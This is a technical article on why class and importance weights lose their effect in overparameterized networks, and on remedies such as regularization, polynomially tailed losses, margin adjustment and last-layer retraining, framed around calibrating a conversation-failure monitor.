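A dataset is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, is positive for every failure and negative for every non-failure. The points where this score equals zero form the decision boundary. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training case, and the maximum-margin classifier has the boundary that makes this distance largest. Only the nearest cases, known as support vectors, determine where this boundary lies, so moving a distant case slightly farther away does not change it.

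In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent, which lowers the loss by repeatedly adjusting the coefficients in small steps, leads to the maximum-margin boundary on separable data. The theorem applies to losses that shrink exponentially as a case moves farther onto the correct side of the boundary, including the logistic loss.

1. Once the model classifies every case correctly, doubling all its coefficients leaves the boundary where it is but lowers the loss on every case. No finite set of coefficients is best, so they keep growing.
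2. As they grow, the cases nearest the boundary account for almost all of the remaining loss.
3. Further training therefore responds almost entirely to those cases and turns the boundary towards the position that leaves the most room on both sides.

Suppose one case is twice as far from the boundary as another, and the coefficients have grown until the two cases have scores of 20 and 10. With an exponential loss, their losses are e⁻²⁰ and e⁻¹⁰, so the nearer case contributes about 22,000 times as much. A weight of 100 on the farther case reduces this ratio to 220. When the scores reach 40 and 20, the ratio is about 485 million, and the same weight reduces it only to 4.85 million. A weight w on a case has the same effect as moving its score closer to zero by ln w, which is 6.9 for a weight of 999, however large the scores have become.

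Wang, Chatterji and colleagues give a shorter argument for why weights cannot change the final boundary. Giving a case a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times in the dataset. The copies lie at the same point, so the nearest cases and the maximum-margin boundary stay the same. Soudry's theorem therefore gives the same classifier for the enlarged dataset as for the original. In the running example, the weights have a ratio of 1 to 999, which is equivalent to repeating every non-failure 999 times.

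Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved this for any positive weights within fixed bounds. They also bounded the distance between the direction of the model's coefficients and the maximum-margin direction after t training steps. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The weights affect only the constant in front of 1/ln t. This constant is smaller when the heaviest weights fall on the cases that determine the maximum-margin boundary, so well-chosen weights can speed up training without changing the direction it converges to.

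### A worked example

The process is easiest to follow with only two training cases. Put a failure with weight w at x = +1 and a non-failure with weight 1 at x = −1. The model's score is ax + b, and it flags a case when the score is positive. With the exponential loss, the total loss is

w e^−(a + b) + e^−(a − b).

Start from a = b = 0 and train by gradient descent in very small steps. If t is the total training time (the step size times the number of steps), the solution is

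a + b = ln(1 + 2wt) and a − b = ln(1 + 2t).

The boundary is where ax + b = 0, which is at x = −b/a. For large t, this is approximately

−ln w / (2 ln 2t + ln w).

If w = 1, the boundary is at 0 throughout, midway between the two cases. If w = 100, it starts much closer to the non-failure and then moves back:

| Training time t | Slope a | Intercept b | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.1 | −0.66 |
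| 100 | 7.6 | 2.3 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 | 12.2 | 2.3 | −0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 2.3 | −0.14 |

The model would classify a new conversation at x = −0.2 as a failure at t = 100 and as a non-failure at t = 10,000. The boundary tends to 0, the maximum-margin position, but so slowly that it comes within 0.05 only at about t = 5 × 10¹⁸.

In this example, the weight permanently shifts the intercept, which settles at (ln w)/2, or 2.3. But the slope keeps growing, so this shift affects the decision for an ever narrower band of new cases.

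If the classes overlap, the weights still affect the result, however long training lasts. If a non-failure is added at x = +1, in the same place as the failure, both cases there must get the same score s, so the model cannot fit all three cases. The combined loss of the two cases at x = +1 is w e⁻ˢ + eˢ, which is smallest at s = (ln w)/2. With the exponential loss, the best score is half the log-odds, so this score corresponds to odds of w to 1, which are the weighted odds of failure at that point.

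Xu and colleagues prove the general version for linear models. They split the data into a separable part and a part that no linear boundary can separate. In the directions that the inseparable part spans, the model converges to a single solution that depends on the importance weights. In the remaining directions, it tends towards a maximum-margin solution that does not depend on them.

### From linear models to neural networks

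The theory for neural networks is less complete. Xu and colleagues consider networks without constant terms, with units such as the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero. They assume that the network separates the training data at some point and that the loss includes a penalty on large coefficients. As this penalty shrinks towards zero, the network with the lowest penalized loss approaches the largest possible margin, whatever the importance weights. But gradient descent may not find that network. Two networks with equal margins can also classify new cases differently.

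Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, studies gradient descent in a medical setting where each patient's weight comes from the outcome of their treatment. The theorem covers two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width and assumes that training converges. Under these conditions, positive weights don't change the maximum-margin problem, but they can change the path of training and, if several solutions tie for the largest margin, which one training reaches.

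Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, point out two weaknesses in this line of theory. First, the limit is known only in restricted settings, and even for two-layer linear networks nobody has rigorously shown that gradient descent reaches the best possible margin. Second, the pull towards the maximum margin appears very late in training, as in the two-case example.

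Their own analysis is about what happens before that. They simplify a network by treating its internal representation of each training case as a set of free numbers, and they use a squared loss. Half of the classes are common and half are rare, with R cases in each common class for every case in a rare one. Without weights, the model first learns to tell the common classes apart, then to separate common from rare, and finally to tell the rare classes apart. The delay between the first and last stage, as a multiple of the time the first one takes, is √R − 1. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, the delay is never more than about 0.41:

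| Common cases per rare case | Delay without weights | Delay with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.13 |
| 999 | 30.6 | 0.37 |

The end state is the same in both columns because the model fits every label exactly. In this analysis, importance weights affect when the model learns about the rare classes, but not what it finally learns.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw a similar order in a real network trained on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without importance weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but not the rare ones until step 183. With importance weights, it improved on all four digits together and was ahead of the unweighted run by step 70.

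### Experiments with cats, dogs and sentences

Byrd and Lipton's study prompted much of the later theory on weighting. In their main experiment, they trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 training photographs of each. They tested 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated every run from nine random starting points.

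Early in training, networks with a heavier weight on dogs classified more test photographs as dogs. The differences then faded, and by the end the weights had no clear relation to the share of images a network classified as dogs. This was also true of photographs from eight other categories, such as ships and frogs, and of images of random noise. All the networks classified 80% to 85% of the cat and dog test photographs correctly.

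Networks trained with different weights could give each label to the same share of photographs and still disagree about individual ones, so Byrd and Lipton also measured agreement. For each weighting, they took a majority vote among the nine runs. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a test photograph. Among runs with the same weights but different random starting points, average agreement was 78%. For photographs from the other eight categories, the figures were 74% and 71%. Changing the weights therefore seems to matter no more than changing the starting point.

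The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a majority vote removes much of the random variation between runs. The 17 voted labels should therefore agree more often than single runs do, even if the weights have some effect. With only two possible labels, a majority of the 17 must also agree on every photograph, so the score is always above 50%. The lack of any trend in the share of dogs is better evidence.

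If two classes don't overlap, weights shouldn't change a good network's predictions. A photograph of a cat is never a dog, so the right label is "cat" under any weights. To test whether weights matter when the labels do overlap, Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training photographs in each class the wrong label. A photograph that clearly shows a cat then has a 5% chance of carrying the label "dog", so the odds against "dog" are 19 to 1. If errors on dogs count more than 19 times as much as errors on cats, "dog" is the better guess for that photograph, and a classifier that followed a weight of 256 would call almost everything a dog. But the networks fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and the weights still had no meaningful effect on the share of photographs the networks assigned to each class.

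Another experiment looked more like a correction for prior shift. Byrd and Lipton trained a small network on all ten image categories, giving one category a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 and dividing the remaining weight equally among the other nine. They weighted test accuracy the same way, as if the shares of the categories had changed in deployment. Training with these weights improved this accuracy early on, but the gain faded with more epochs.

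The effect of importance weights also faded in a text task. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In all their experiments, the weighted networks began to converge on similar predictions only long after they had fitted the training data perfectly.

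Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the image experiments with 500 epochs, three starting points and weights up to 128:1. At first, the share of test photographs classified as dogs depended on the weights, but by around epoch 230 it was about half for every weighting. Vo also tested points that form two interlocking crescents, which a straight line cannot separate. After 10,000 epochs, the weights still affected the predictions of a logistic regression but not those of a small network. This is consistent with the theory, because only the logistic regression could not avoid misclassifying some points.

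### What changing the class mix does

The experiments so far used equal numbers of cats and dogs and varied the weights. A developer with an enriched sample instead has the wrong class mix and wants to correct it with weights. Byrd and Lipton simulated this in the experiment described earlier, where they removed examples from one class and used weights to compensate.

Networks trained on more of one class assigned more photographs to that class, including photographs of neither cats nor dogs, and more images of random noise. The weights did not undo this. Vo found the same for cat and dog mixes between 4:1 and 16:1. In the crescent data, however, with a 10:1 mix, weights helped the small network predict about as accurately as if it had trained on balanced data. In some of Vo's plots, the unweighted network gives every point the same label, which suggests that training was still at an early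 stage, before the effect of the weights had faded.

Adding a new case has a different effect from repeating an old one because the new case lies somewhere else. Suppose non-failures are spread evenly between −1 and 0 on a scale, and failures between 0 and 1. With 1,000 training cases of each, the nearest case on each side is about 0.001 from zero, so the maximum-margin boundary is almost exactly at zero. With 1,000 non-failures and only 10 failures, the nearest failure is on average 0.09 from zero. The boundary then lies at about 0.045, and the model misses 4.5% of new failures. Giving each of the 10 failures a weight of 100 doesn't move the boundary, but collecting 990 more failures does. The small-sample bias of logistic regression also comes from having too few distinct rare cases.

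In theory, relying on weights can leave a high error rate. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues analyze a linear model with many more features than training cases, where one class far outnumbers the other in training but the two are equally common in the test data. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier gets at least one in eight test cases wrong. Weighting the usual logistic loss cannot prevent this, since training leads to that classifier regardless of the weights.

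Enrichment does no harm in the example with the scale from −1 to 1. The classes don't overlap, so zero is the right boundary whether failures make up 50% of conversations or 0.1%. Enrichment causes errors when the classes overlap. A network that has memorized the 100 conversations containing a claim to have checked a source will probably classify most new conversations with that claim as failures, even though fewer than 1 in 100 of them are failures in deployment, and class weights will not prevent this.

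This creates a risk of correcting twice or not at all. If the weights have worked, the network's outputs are already deployment probabilities, and prior correction would divide the odds by 999 a second time. If the weights have lost their effect, the outputs still describe the enriched sample and need the whole correction. After a moderate amount of training, the outputs may be somewhere in between, so that neither applying the full correction nor skipping it is right. Recalibrating on held-out data avoids having to guess how much effect the weights had.

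A network that has interpolated its training data may also give scores so extreme that prior correction changes few decisions. Subtracting 6.9 from log-odds of 20 leaves 13.1, which is still a probability above 99.99%.

### How far the result applies

The theorems describe what happens as training time goes to infinity, but developers always stop sooner. The weights' remaining effect depends on the network and how long it is trained. Common methods such as early stopping, L2 regularization (a penalty on large coefficients) and batch normalization (rescaling values inside the network) can preserve some of this effect.

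Fine-tuning is the exception AI developers are most likely to encounter. Byrd and Lipton trained their BERT models for only three or four epochs, far too few for the weights to stop mattering. They similarly note that a 2018 study by Lipton and colleagues, which used importance weights to correct for label shift in image networks, trained for only 10 epochs. Some networks in Byrd and Lipton's own experiments needed up to 200 epochs before test accuracy converged. Weights can therefore work after 10 epochs and still have no effect after 1,000.

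Tests of this effect on today's large language models are hard to find. Research on weighting in these models mostly tests whether a scheme improves an ordinary training run. *DataFlex* (2026) reviews several such schemes. One, by Sow and colleagues, gives larger weights to examples with a higher loss, and it improved convergence and overall performance. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on mathematics problems. Weighting whole examples worked better than weighting tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), because the model with token weights struggled to learn the mathematics. Both results are evidence that weights can change the outcome of an ordinary run, but neither shows how much of the effect would remain after a hundred epochs.

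The effect of importance weights may depend on the kind of training. When a language model learns to predict the next word from a huge collection of text, the same opening words can continue in many ways. The classes therefore overlap and the loss stays well above zero, so weights should keep their effect. A monitor fine-tuned on 2,000 labelled conversations is closer to Byrd and Lipton's setting, because a large model can memorize 2,000 labels.

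A developer can check whether class weights are having an effect by training the monitor with and without them and counting how many held-out conversations each version scores above 50%. If the weights work, the weighted version should flag far fewer, since 50% on the deployment scale corresponds to 99.9% on the enriched one. If the two counts are about the same, and many of the unweighted scores were not extreme, the weights have had little effect.

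## What restores the effect of importance weights

A class weight's effect fades when a network fits every training label, because the network's scores keep growing while the weight only shifts each score by a constant. A developer can prevent this by keeping the scores from growing, using a loss function under which a weight multiplies scores instead of shifting them, setting each class's margin directly, or changing the data so that the model can no longer fit every label.

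Most studies of these remedies start with too few rare cases, weight the rare class up, and test on data with equal class shares. A developer who wants deployment probabilities from an enriched sample has to weight the rare class down instead. Weighting works the same way in both directions, but a good result in these studies means balanced decisions, which is not the same as accurate probabilities.

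### Keeping the scores from growing

With L2 regularization's penalty on large coefficients, the total loss in the two-case example (with a weight of 100 on the failure) becomes

100 e^−(a + b) + e^−(a − b) + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

The penalty stops the slope a from growing forever, so training now settles on a single solution. Where that solution lies depends on λ, the strength of the penalty:

| Penalty λ | Slope a | Intercept b | Boundary |
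|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | −0.64 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.8 | −0.45 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 2.0 | −0.26 |
| 0.000001 | 14.2 | 2.1 | −0.15 |

The weight is 100 in every row, but its effect on the boundary varies fourfold, which is why Byrd and Lipton object to L2 regularization. A developer chooses the weight from the class shares, but the size of its effect then depends on a seemingly unrelated setting that nobody has a principled way to choose.

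Early stopping has the same drawback. Without a penalty, the slope in this example reached 7.6 at training time 100, with the boundary at −0.30. A penalty of 0.001 held the slope at 7.9 and put the boundary at −0.26. Both remedies cap the slope, and the developer has to decide where.

Byrd and Lipton tried a penalty coefficient of 0.001. On simulated points, both a logistic regression and a small network then assigned less of the space to the class with the smaller weight. In the cat and dog networks, the penalty slowed the convergence of differently weighted models and preserved some of the weights' effect.

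Dropout did not help, though developers often use it interchangeably with L2 regularization. It sets a random share of a network's hidden units (half in these experiments) to zero at each training step, and networks trained with it behaved much like those with no regularization. Byrd and Lipton attribute this to dropout not penalizing large coefficients, which fits the idea that the weights' effect fades because scores grow.

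Batch normalization is harder to explain. In residual networks, a common design for images, the importance weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but the effect vanished when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalization. The technique limits the size of the values in every layer except the last, but the last layer's coefficients and the scores still became large, so Byrd and Lipton suspect some other mechanism. BERT uses a related technique, layer normalization, and its predictions under different weights still converged after about 100 epochs. A developer therefore can't assume that every kind of normalization will preserve the effect of the weights.

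#### Why weights help early in training

The analysis by Zhao and Thrampoulidis also explains why stopping early can work so well. In their simplified network, the time needed to learn a distinction between two classes is inversely proportional to how strongly that distinction appears in the labels. A larger weight on those classes speeds up the learning, and weighting removes most of the delay for rare classes.

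Suppose common cases outnumber rare ones ten to one, and a developer stops training halfway to the point where an unweighted network can tell the rare classes apart. Her model can then separate the common classes whether or not she used importance weights, but it can separate the rare classes only if she used them.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, weighting sped up the learning of rare digits in every combination they tried. The unweighted network's loss on the rare digits rose at first. The weighted network classified 0 and 1 correctly from the start when they were rare, but took longer when the rare digits were 2 and 3.

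This is less encouraging for a developer who weights an enriched sample to match deployment. By the same reasoning, a weight of 0.002 on every failure would slow the model in learning to distinguish kinds of failure, such as harassment and fabricated searches. The weights would recreate the imbalance she removed by enriching the sample.

### A loss that keeps the weights

Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' fading effect to the exponential shape of the logistic loss, which makes the cases nearest the decision boundary dominate more as the scores grow. If the loss were 1/z instead, where z is the score in the correct direction, a case half as far from the boundary as another would contribute twice as much loss. A weight of 100 on the farther case would then outweigh that difference however large the scores became.

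Their *polynomially tailed* loss equals 1/z^α when z is at least 1, with α greater than 0, and is a rescaled logistic loss below that. (The switching point can also be somewhere other than 1.) They proved that on separable data, gradient descent with a linear model and this loss converges to the direction that minimizes

the sum over all cases of (weight of the case) / z^α,

among coefficients of fixed total size that classify every case correctly. The weights appear in this formula, so they still influence the classifier after unlimited training. The starting point of training and the shape of the loss below the switching point have no effect on the limit.

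In the two-case example with α = 1, the failure's score ends up w^(1/3) times as far from zero as the non-failure's. The boundary is therefore at

−(w^(1/3) − 1) / (w^(1/3) + 1),

which is −0.65 for w = 100. With the exponential loss and no penalty, it drifted back to 0.

#### Why the theory calls for cubed weights

The weight acts only through its cube root, so a weight of 100 has a smaller effect than its size suggests. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer should cube the usual importance weight. Their setting has many more features than training cases, and the feature vectors of different cases are nearly at right angles to each other. Each case's score then depends mostly on the updates that the case itself has caused. The argument has three steps:

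1. Under the loss 1/z, a case with weight w pushes its own score up at a rate proportional to w/z². The score therefore grows in proportion to w^(1/3), and so does the total push from that case.
2. If the common class has τ times as many cases as the rare class, and only the rare cases carry a weight w, the common class's total push is τ/w^(1/3) times that of the rare class.
3. The two classes have equal influence when this ratio is 1, so w has to be τ³.

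With ten common cases for every rare one, giving rare cases the usual weight of 10 leaves the common class with 4.6 times the influence of the rare class. A weight of 1,000 makes their influence equal. Wang and colleagues prove that any weight between half and twice τ³ works in this setting, where τ is the ratio of common to rare cases. With such a weight, their bound on the error falls exponentially with the number of training cases divided by τ, which is roughly the number of rare cases. In a simulation with 100 training cases, a million features and a ratio of 10.1, a weight of τ³ gave almost equal error rates on the two classes.

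Older advice is to shrink the weights. Kimura and Hino describe Shimodaira's method of raising each importance weight to a power between 0 and 1, which adds some bias but makes the fit more stable. This suits models that respond fully to weights, where a few heavily weighted cases can dominate. Cubing the weights compensates for a network that responds too weakly, but it brings back the instability. In the running example, cubing increases the ratio between the weights from 999 to almost a billion. In their first experiments, Wang and colleagues used the largest power that still allowed stable training, which was 1.5 on one dataset and 2 on the other.

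#### Experiments with cats, dogs and faces

The first dataset had 5,000 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, and Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of them for validation. They used Byrd and Lipton's network and tested it on 1,000 photographs of each animal. The second dataset was 2% of the training set of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Hair color and sex divided the photographs into four groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33, and the test set had 180 photographs from each group.

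They trained every network past the point of fitting all the training labels and averaged the results over ten random starting points. The table also includes early-stopped networks, taken from the checkpoint with the best weighted validation accuracy.

| Test accuracy | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial tail | Faces, cross-entropy | Faces, polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
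| No weights | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Usual weights | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Weights raised to a power | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Usual weights, stopped early | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Weights raised to a power, stopped early | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

In fully trained networks, importance weights did not help with cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss for any number of classes. They improved results with the polynomially tailed loss, and larger weights improved them more. With the same weights, the polynomially tailed loss beat cross-entropy by up to 5.6 points on cats and dogs and up to 4.0 points on faces.

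Early stopping removed much of this advantage. Ordinary cross-entropy with the usual weights and early stopping beat every fully trained network in the table on faces, and came within half a point of the best one on cats and dogs. The new loss is therefore most useful to a developer who has to train past interpolation or has too few held-out cases to choose a stopping point. The cats and dogs experiment had only about 100 dogs for validation, and a developer with 30 failures may not want to set any aside.

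All the accuracies on cats and dogs are low, given that guessing scores 50%. Byrd and Lipton's networks scored 80% to 85% with 5,000 photographs of each animal. No choice of loss or weights made up for the missing dog photographs.

In a second round, Wang and colleagues tuned α and the power of the weights, and accuracy on cats and dogs rose to 67.3%. The paper highlights a gain of 9 points over weighted cross-entropy, which reached 57.8%. Unweighted cross-entropy reached 60.5%, so the gain over the simplest baseline was about 7 points. Tuning selected cubed weights for the animals, as the theory suggests, but with α = 2 instead of 1.

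### Changing the margins

Several other methods change how far each class's cases must lie from the boundary. They differ mainly in whether they add a constant to the scores or multiply them.

- *Label-distribution-aware margins* add class-dependent constants, so that rare classes have to win by more.
- The *logit-adjusted loss* adds τ ln N to the score of each class during training, where N is the number of training cases in the class and τ is a setting (not the class ratio above).
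- *Class-dependent temperatures* divide each class's score by a number of its own.
- The *vector-scaling loss* both multiplies and adds.

Adding a constant ln w to a score has the same effect as using an importance weight w, so its effect fades in the same way. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, note that the logit-adjusted loss ends up at the ordinary maximum-margin classifier if training goes on long enough.

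Multiplying the score differences does change the limit. Mor and Carmon study a version they call margin adjustment, which divides each case's score differences by a number δ that depends on its class. Gradient descent then converges to the classifier with the smallest coefficients that gives every case a score difference of at least its class's δ. In the two-case example, setting δ to 4.64 for the failure and 1 for the non-failure puts the boundary at −0.65 permanently. The polynomially tailed loss with a weight of 100 gives the same boundary, because 4.64 is the cube root of 100.

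Class-dependent temperatures are also multiplicative, but Mor and Carmon show that they have no effect on the final classifier when there are only two classes. This is because, for cases of both classes, the training condition compares the failure score divided by its temperature with the non-failure score divided by its own. With three or more classes, the method can leave some training cases misclassified. A developer who classifies conversations only as failures or non-failures should therefore use margin adjustment instead.

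Wang and colleagues compared these methods on images of cats and dogs, again training until the networks fitted every label. They tuned each method on the same validation set.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 60.5% | 0.8 |
| Label-distribution-aware margins | 58.7% | 1.6 |
| Class-dependent temperatures | 60.2% | 1.6 |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 66.9% | 2.1 |
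| Vector-scaling loss, settings near those first published | 58.6% | 1.4 |
| Vector-scaling loss, wider search | 69.3% | 0.9 |
| Polynomially tailed loss with cubed weights | 67.3% | 0.8 |

Class-dependent temperatures did no better than cross-entropy, as Mor and Carmon's result for two classes would suggest. The logit-adjusted loss did well, although its effect should fade in the limit. This is probably because the networks had fitted every label but were still far from the limit. The best setting was τ = 3. With ten cats per dog, this shifts the scores by 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9, which is equivalent to a weight ratio of 1,000. The polynomially tailed loss used the same cubed ratio.

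The wider search raised the result for the vector-scaling loss by more than 10 points, which is more than the gap between most of the methods. Byrd and Lipton's complaint about L2 regularization also applies here, because each method adds at least one setting that the class shares do not determine.

Mor and Carmon try to use theory to reduce the tuning. In their model, each class is a cloud of points with many features. Ordinary training fails on rare classes because noise from the common class's examples dominates the coefficients learned for the rare class. They derive near-optimal settings for margin adjustment and for logit adjustment applied after training. The logit adjustment shifts the outputs by class-dependent constants, much as prior correction does.

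Logit adjustment does better than margin adjustment if all classes are equally distinctive or if the larger classes are more distinctive. Otherwise, margin adjustment may do better. Class-dependent temperatures can do arbitrarily badly in cases where both other methods work. The derived settings worked well on three image datasets with a kernel classifier (a model that compares each new image with the training images). When Mor and Carmon fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained model for images and text, the derived setting for logit adjustment did about as well as ordinary tuning.

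### Discarding common cases

Undersampling affects even a fully trained network because it removes training points instead of reweighting them. Byrd and Lipton suggest it as an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough.

In the earlier example with 1,000 non-failures between −1 and 0 and 10 failures between 0 and 1, the model missed 4.5% of new failures. If the developer keeps only 10 non-failures, the nearest case on each side is about 0.09 from zero. The boundary is at zero on average but varies more from sample to sample. The model misses about 2.2% of failures and wrongly flags about 2.2% of non-failures.

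The average of the two error rates hardly changes, but the two rates are now about equal, which is a serious problem in deployment. Among 1,000 failures and 999,000 non-failures, undersampling would catch 23 more failures but produce about 21,600 more false alarms.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, undersampling scored 58.5% on cats and dogs, below unweighted cross-entropy. On faces, it raised accuracy on the worst of the four groups from 43.1% to 72.1%, the highest of any method. But the smallest group had 33 photographs, so balancing the groups left only about 130, and the standard error was 8.6 points.

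The closest competing method was distributionally robust optimization, which gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Combined with the polynomially tailed loss, it reached 66.5% accuracy on the worst group (standard error 1.9) and had the best average accuracy, 86.7% against 82.3% for undersampling. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Sagawa and colleagues that this kind of training needs regularization when the loss is cross-entropy.

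A developer who already has an enriched sample gains little from undersampling non-failures. To match deployment through the data alone, she would have to add 998,000 non-failures to the running example or keep only one in 1,000 failures.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another remedy is to apply the weights to only a small part of the network. In *last-layer retraining*, the developer first trains the whole network in the ordinary way. She then freezes everything except the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score, and fits a new final layer on data the network has not seen.

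The second dataset has to be new because the network has learned features that separate its own training cases perfectly. On held-out cases, the same features overlap, so a linear layer with few coefficients has to make some errors, and the weights determine which ones. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) lists three ways to prepare the second stage:

- *Deep feature reweighting* balances the held-out data across groups, such as the four in the hair experiment, which requires a group label for every case.
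- Class-balanced retraining only equalizes the classes, often leaving groups within each class unbalanced.
- *Automatic feature reweighting* keeps the original mix and uses a weighted loss instead.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal in this second stage. Their analysis assumes a squared loss and two clouds of points with the same spread in every direction. If r is the number of common cases per rare case, d the number of features and n the number of rare cases, the weight on the rare class should be

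r + (r − 1) × d / (2n − d).

When there are many rare cases per feature, the formula gives a weight close to r, the usual weight. With 1,000 rare cases, 99,000 common ones and 100 features, it gives 104 instead of 99. With 1,000 features, it gives 197. If the number of features reaches twice the number of rare cases, the rare class has a higher error than the common class at any weight.

One of their examples has 20% rare cases, one feature for every five cases, and clouds whose centers lie four standard deviations apart. The weights and error rates below follow from their equations.

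| Second stage | Error on rare class | Error on common class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Usual weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Adjusted weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Undersampling to equal classes | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The adjusted weight improves on the usual weight by only 0.2 points on the rare class here and does worse on the common class, although Stromberg and colleagues describe the improvement as strong. Almost all the benefit comes from using weights at all. Undersampling does much worse than weighting because it discards three-quarters of the common cases, but the two methods become equivalent as the data grow. The proof that the adjusted weight is best assumes that raising a class's weight always lowers that class's error, which held in the paper's simulations.

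They tested the formula on real images, using a network first fine-tuned on the full training set. The tasks were to recognize straight hair, which 21% of the photographs had, and to tell airplanes (9%) from trucks. Only a few of the last layer's features carried useful information, so they replaced d in the formula with an "effective" number of features, the number of directions that capture 99% of the variation. This was three for hair and two for vehicles.

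With 20 held-out photographs, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of the usual 3.8 for hair, and 21.5 instead of 10.1 for vehicles. The larger weights clearly improved results on the worse of the two classes, although the results were noisy and 20 vehicles include only one or two airplanes. With 1,000 photographs of hair, the formula's weight is nearly equal to the usual one, and neither weight gave the best results. Stromberg and colleagues suspect the cause was a small difference between the validation and test data, or a network that generalized poorly.

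### Costs and calibration

| Remedy | Effect after unlimited training | Main cost | Meaning of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization | Depends on the penalty | Tuning the penalty | Log-odds pulled towards zero |
| Early stopping | Not applicable, since training ends first | Held-out rare cases to choose when to stop | Somewhere between sample and deployment odds |
| Polynomially tailed loss | Remains | Tuning two settings; instability with large weights | Not log-odds |
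| Additive margins, logit-adjusted loss | Fades | Tuning one setting | Log-odds with a shift that fades |
| Margin adjustment, vector-scaling loss | Remains | Tuning one or two settings | Not log-odds |
| Undersampling | Remains | Discarded cases | Log-odds for the new class mix |
| Last-layer retraining | Remains if the new data are not separable | Labelled cases kept out of the first stage | Log-odds with a logistic loss |

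(The last column describes a model that has not memorized its data.)

These experiments measured accuracy, either averaged over classes or for the worst class or group, but not calibration. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that weights inversely proportional to class frequency are meant to improve balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, however rare. A network can improve on this measure while its probabilities get worse, because accuracy depends only on which side of a cutoff each case falls.

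The polynomially tailed loss is a clear example. Suppose a group of conversations looks identical to the network, and a known share of them are failures. The logistic loss leads to a score equal to the log-odds of that share. The loss from Wang and colleagues' first experiments leads to a different score, so the usual conversion into a probability gives the wrong answer:

| True share of failures | Log-odds | Score under the polynomially tailed loss | Probability from that score |
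|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 17.7 | 99.999998% |

The score still rises with the true share of failures, so the ranking is unaffected and recalibration can repair the probabilities. At the high end, the score grows roughly with the square root of the odds instead of their logarithm, so Platt scaling would fit poorly. Isotonic regression only requires that the score and the true share rise together, but it needs more examples of failures.

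Tuning for accuracy can also distort the probabilities from a loss that would otherwise give usable ones. If a network has not memorized its data, a logit-adjusted loss with τ = 1 gives the odds for a balanced dataset, which prior correction can convert to deployment odds. With τ = 3 and ten common cases per rare one, the odds of the rare class are 100 times the balanced odds. A developer who selects τ by balanced accuracy therefore has to recalibrate before reading the scores as probabilities.

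Last-layer retraining is the most direct way to restore calibrated probabilities, though Stromberg and colleagues did not use it for that. With a logistic loss, the second stage is an ordinary logistic regression on the network's features, so a developer can correct it for enrichment with class weights or by adjusting the intercept. The correction requires far fewer features than failures. If a monitor's last layer has 4,000 features and the developer has held out 500 failures and 500 non-failures, a linear layer can fit all 1,000 labels, and the effect of the weights will fade again. She can first reduce the features to the 10 or 20 directions with the most variation. If the only feature is the network's own score, last-layer retraining is the same as Platt scaling.

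## Repeating rare examples in training and memorization

A developer can put extra copies of each failure in the training set instead of multiplying its loss by a weight. If she has 100 failures and 100,000 non-failures and wants the two classes to be equally common in training, she has to include each failure 1,000 times. After three epochs, the model has trained on each failure 3,000 times and on each non-failure three times. With so many repetitions, a large model may learn to recognize those 100 conversations without learning what makes them failures.

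### One large step or many small ones

A thousand copies of a failure contribute the same total loss over the training set as one copy with a weight of 1,000. But networks train by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each small batch of cases, so the two methods produce different updates.

Suppose each batch holds one case. With weights, the model trains on a failure about once in 1,000 steps and then makes a huge update. With copies, it trains on a failure every other step and makes an ordinary update. Each ordinary update depends on the model's current error, so the updates shrink as the model improves. Suppose a failure's score starts at 0 (a probability of 50%), and each ordinary step on that failure raises the score by 0.01 times the model's error on it. One step with a weight of 1,000 raises the score to 5, or 99.3%, while a thousand ordinary steps raise it only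 to about 2.2, or 90%.

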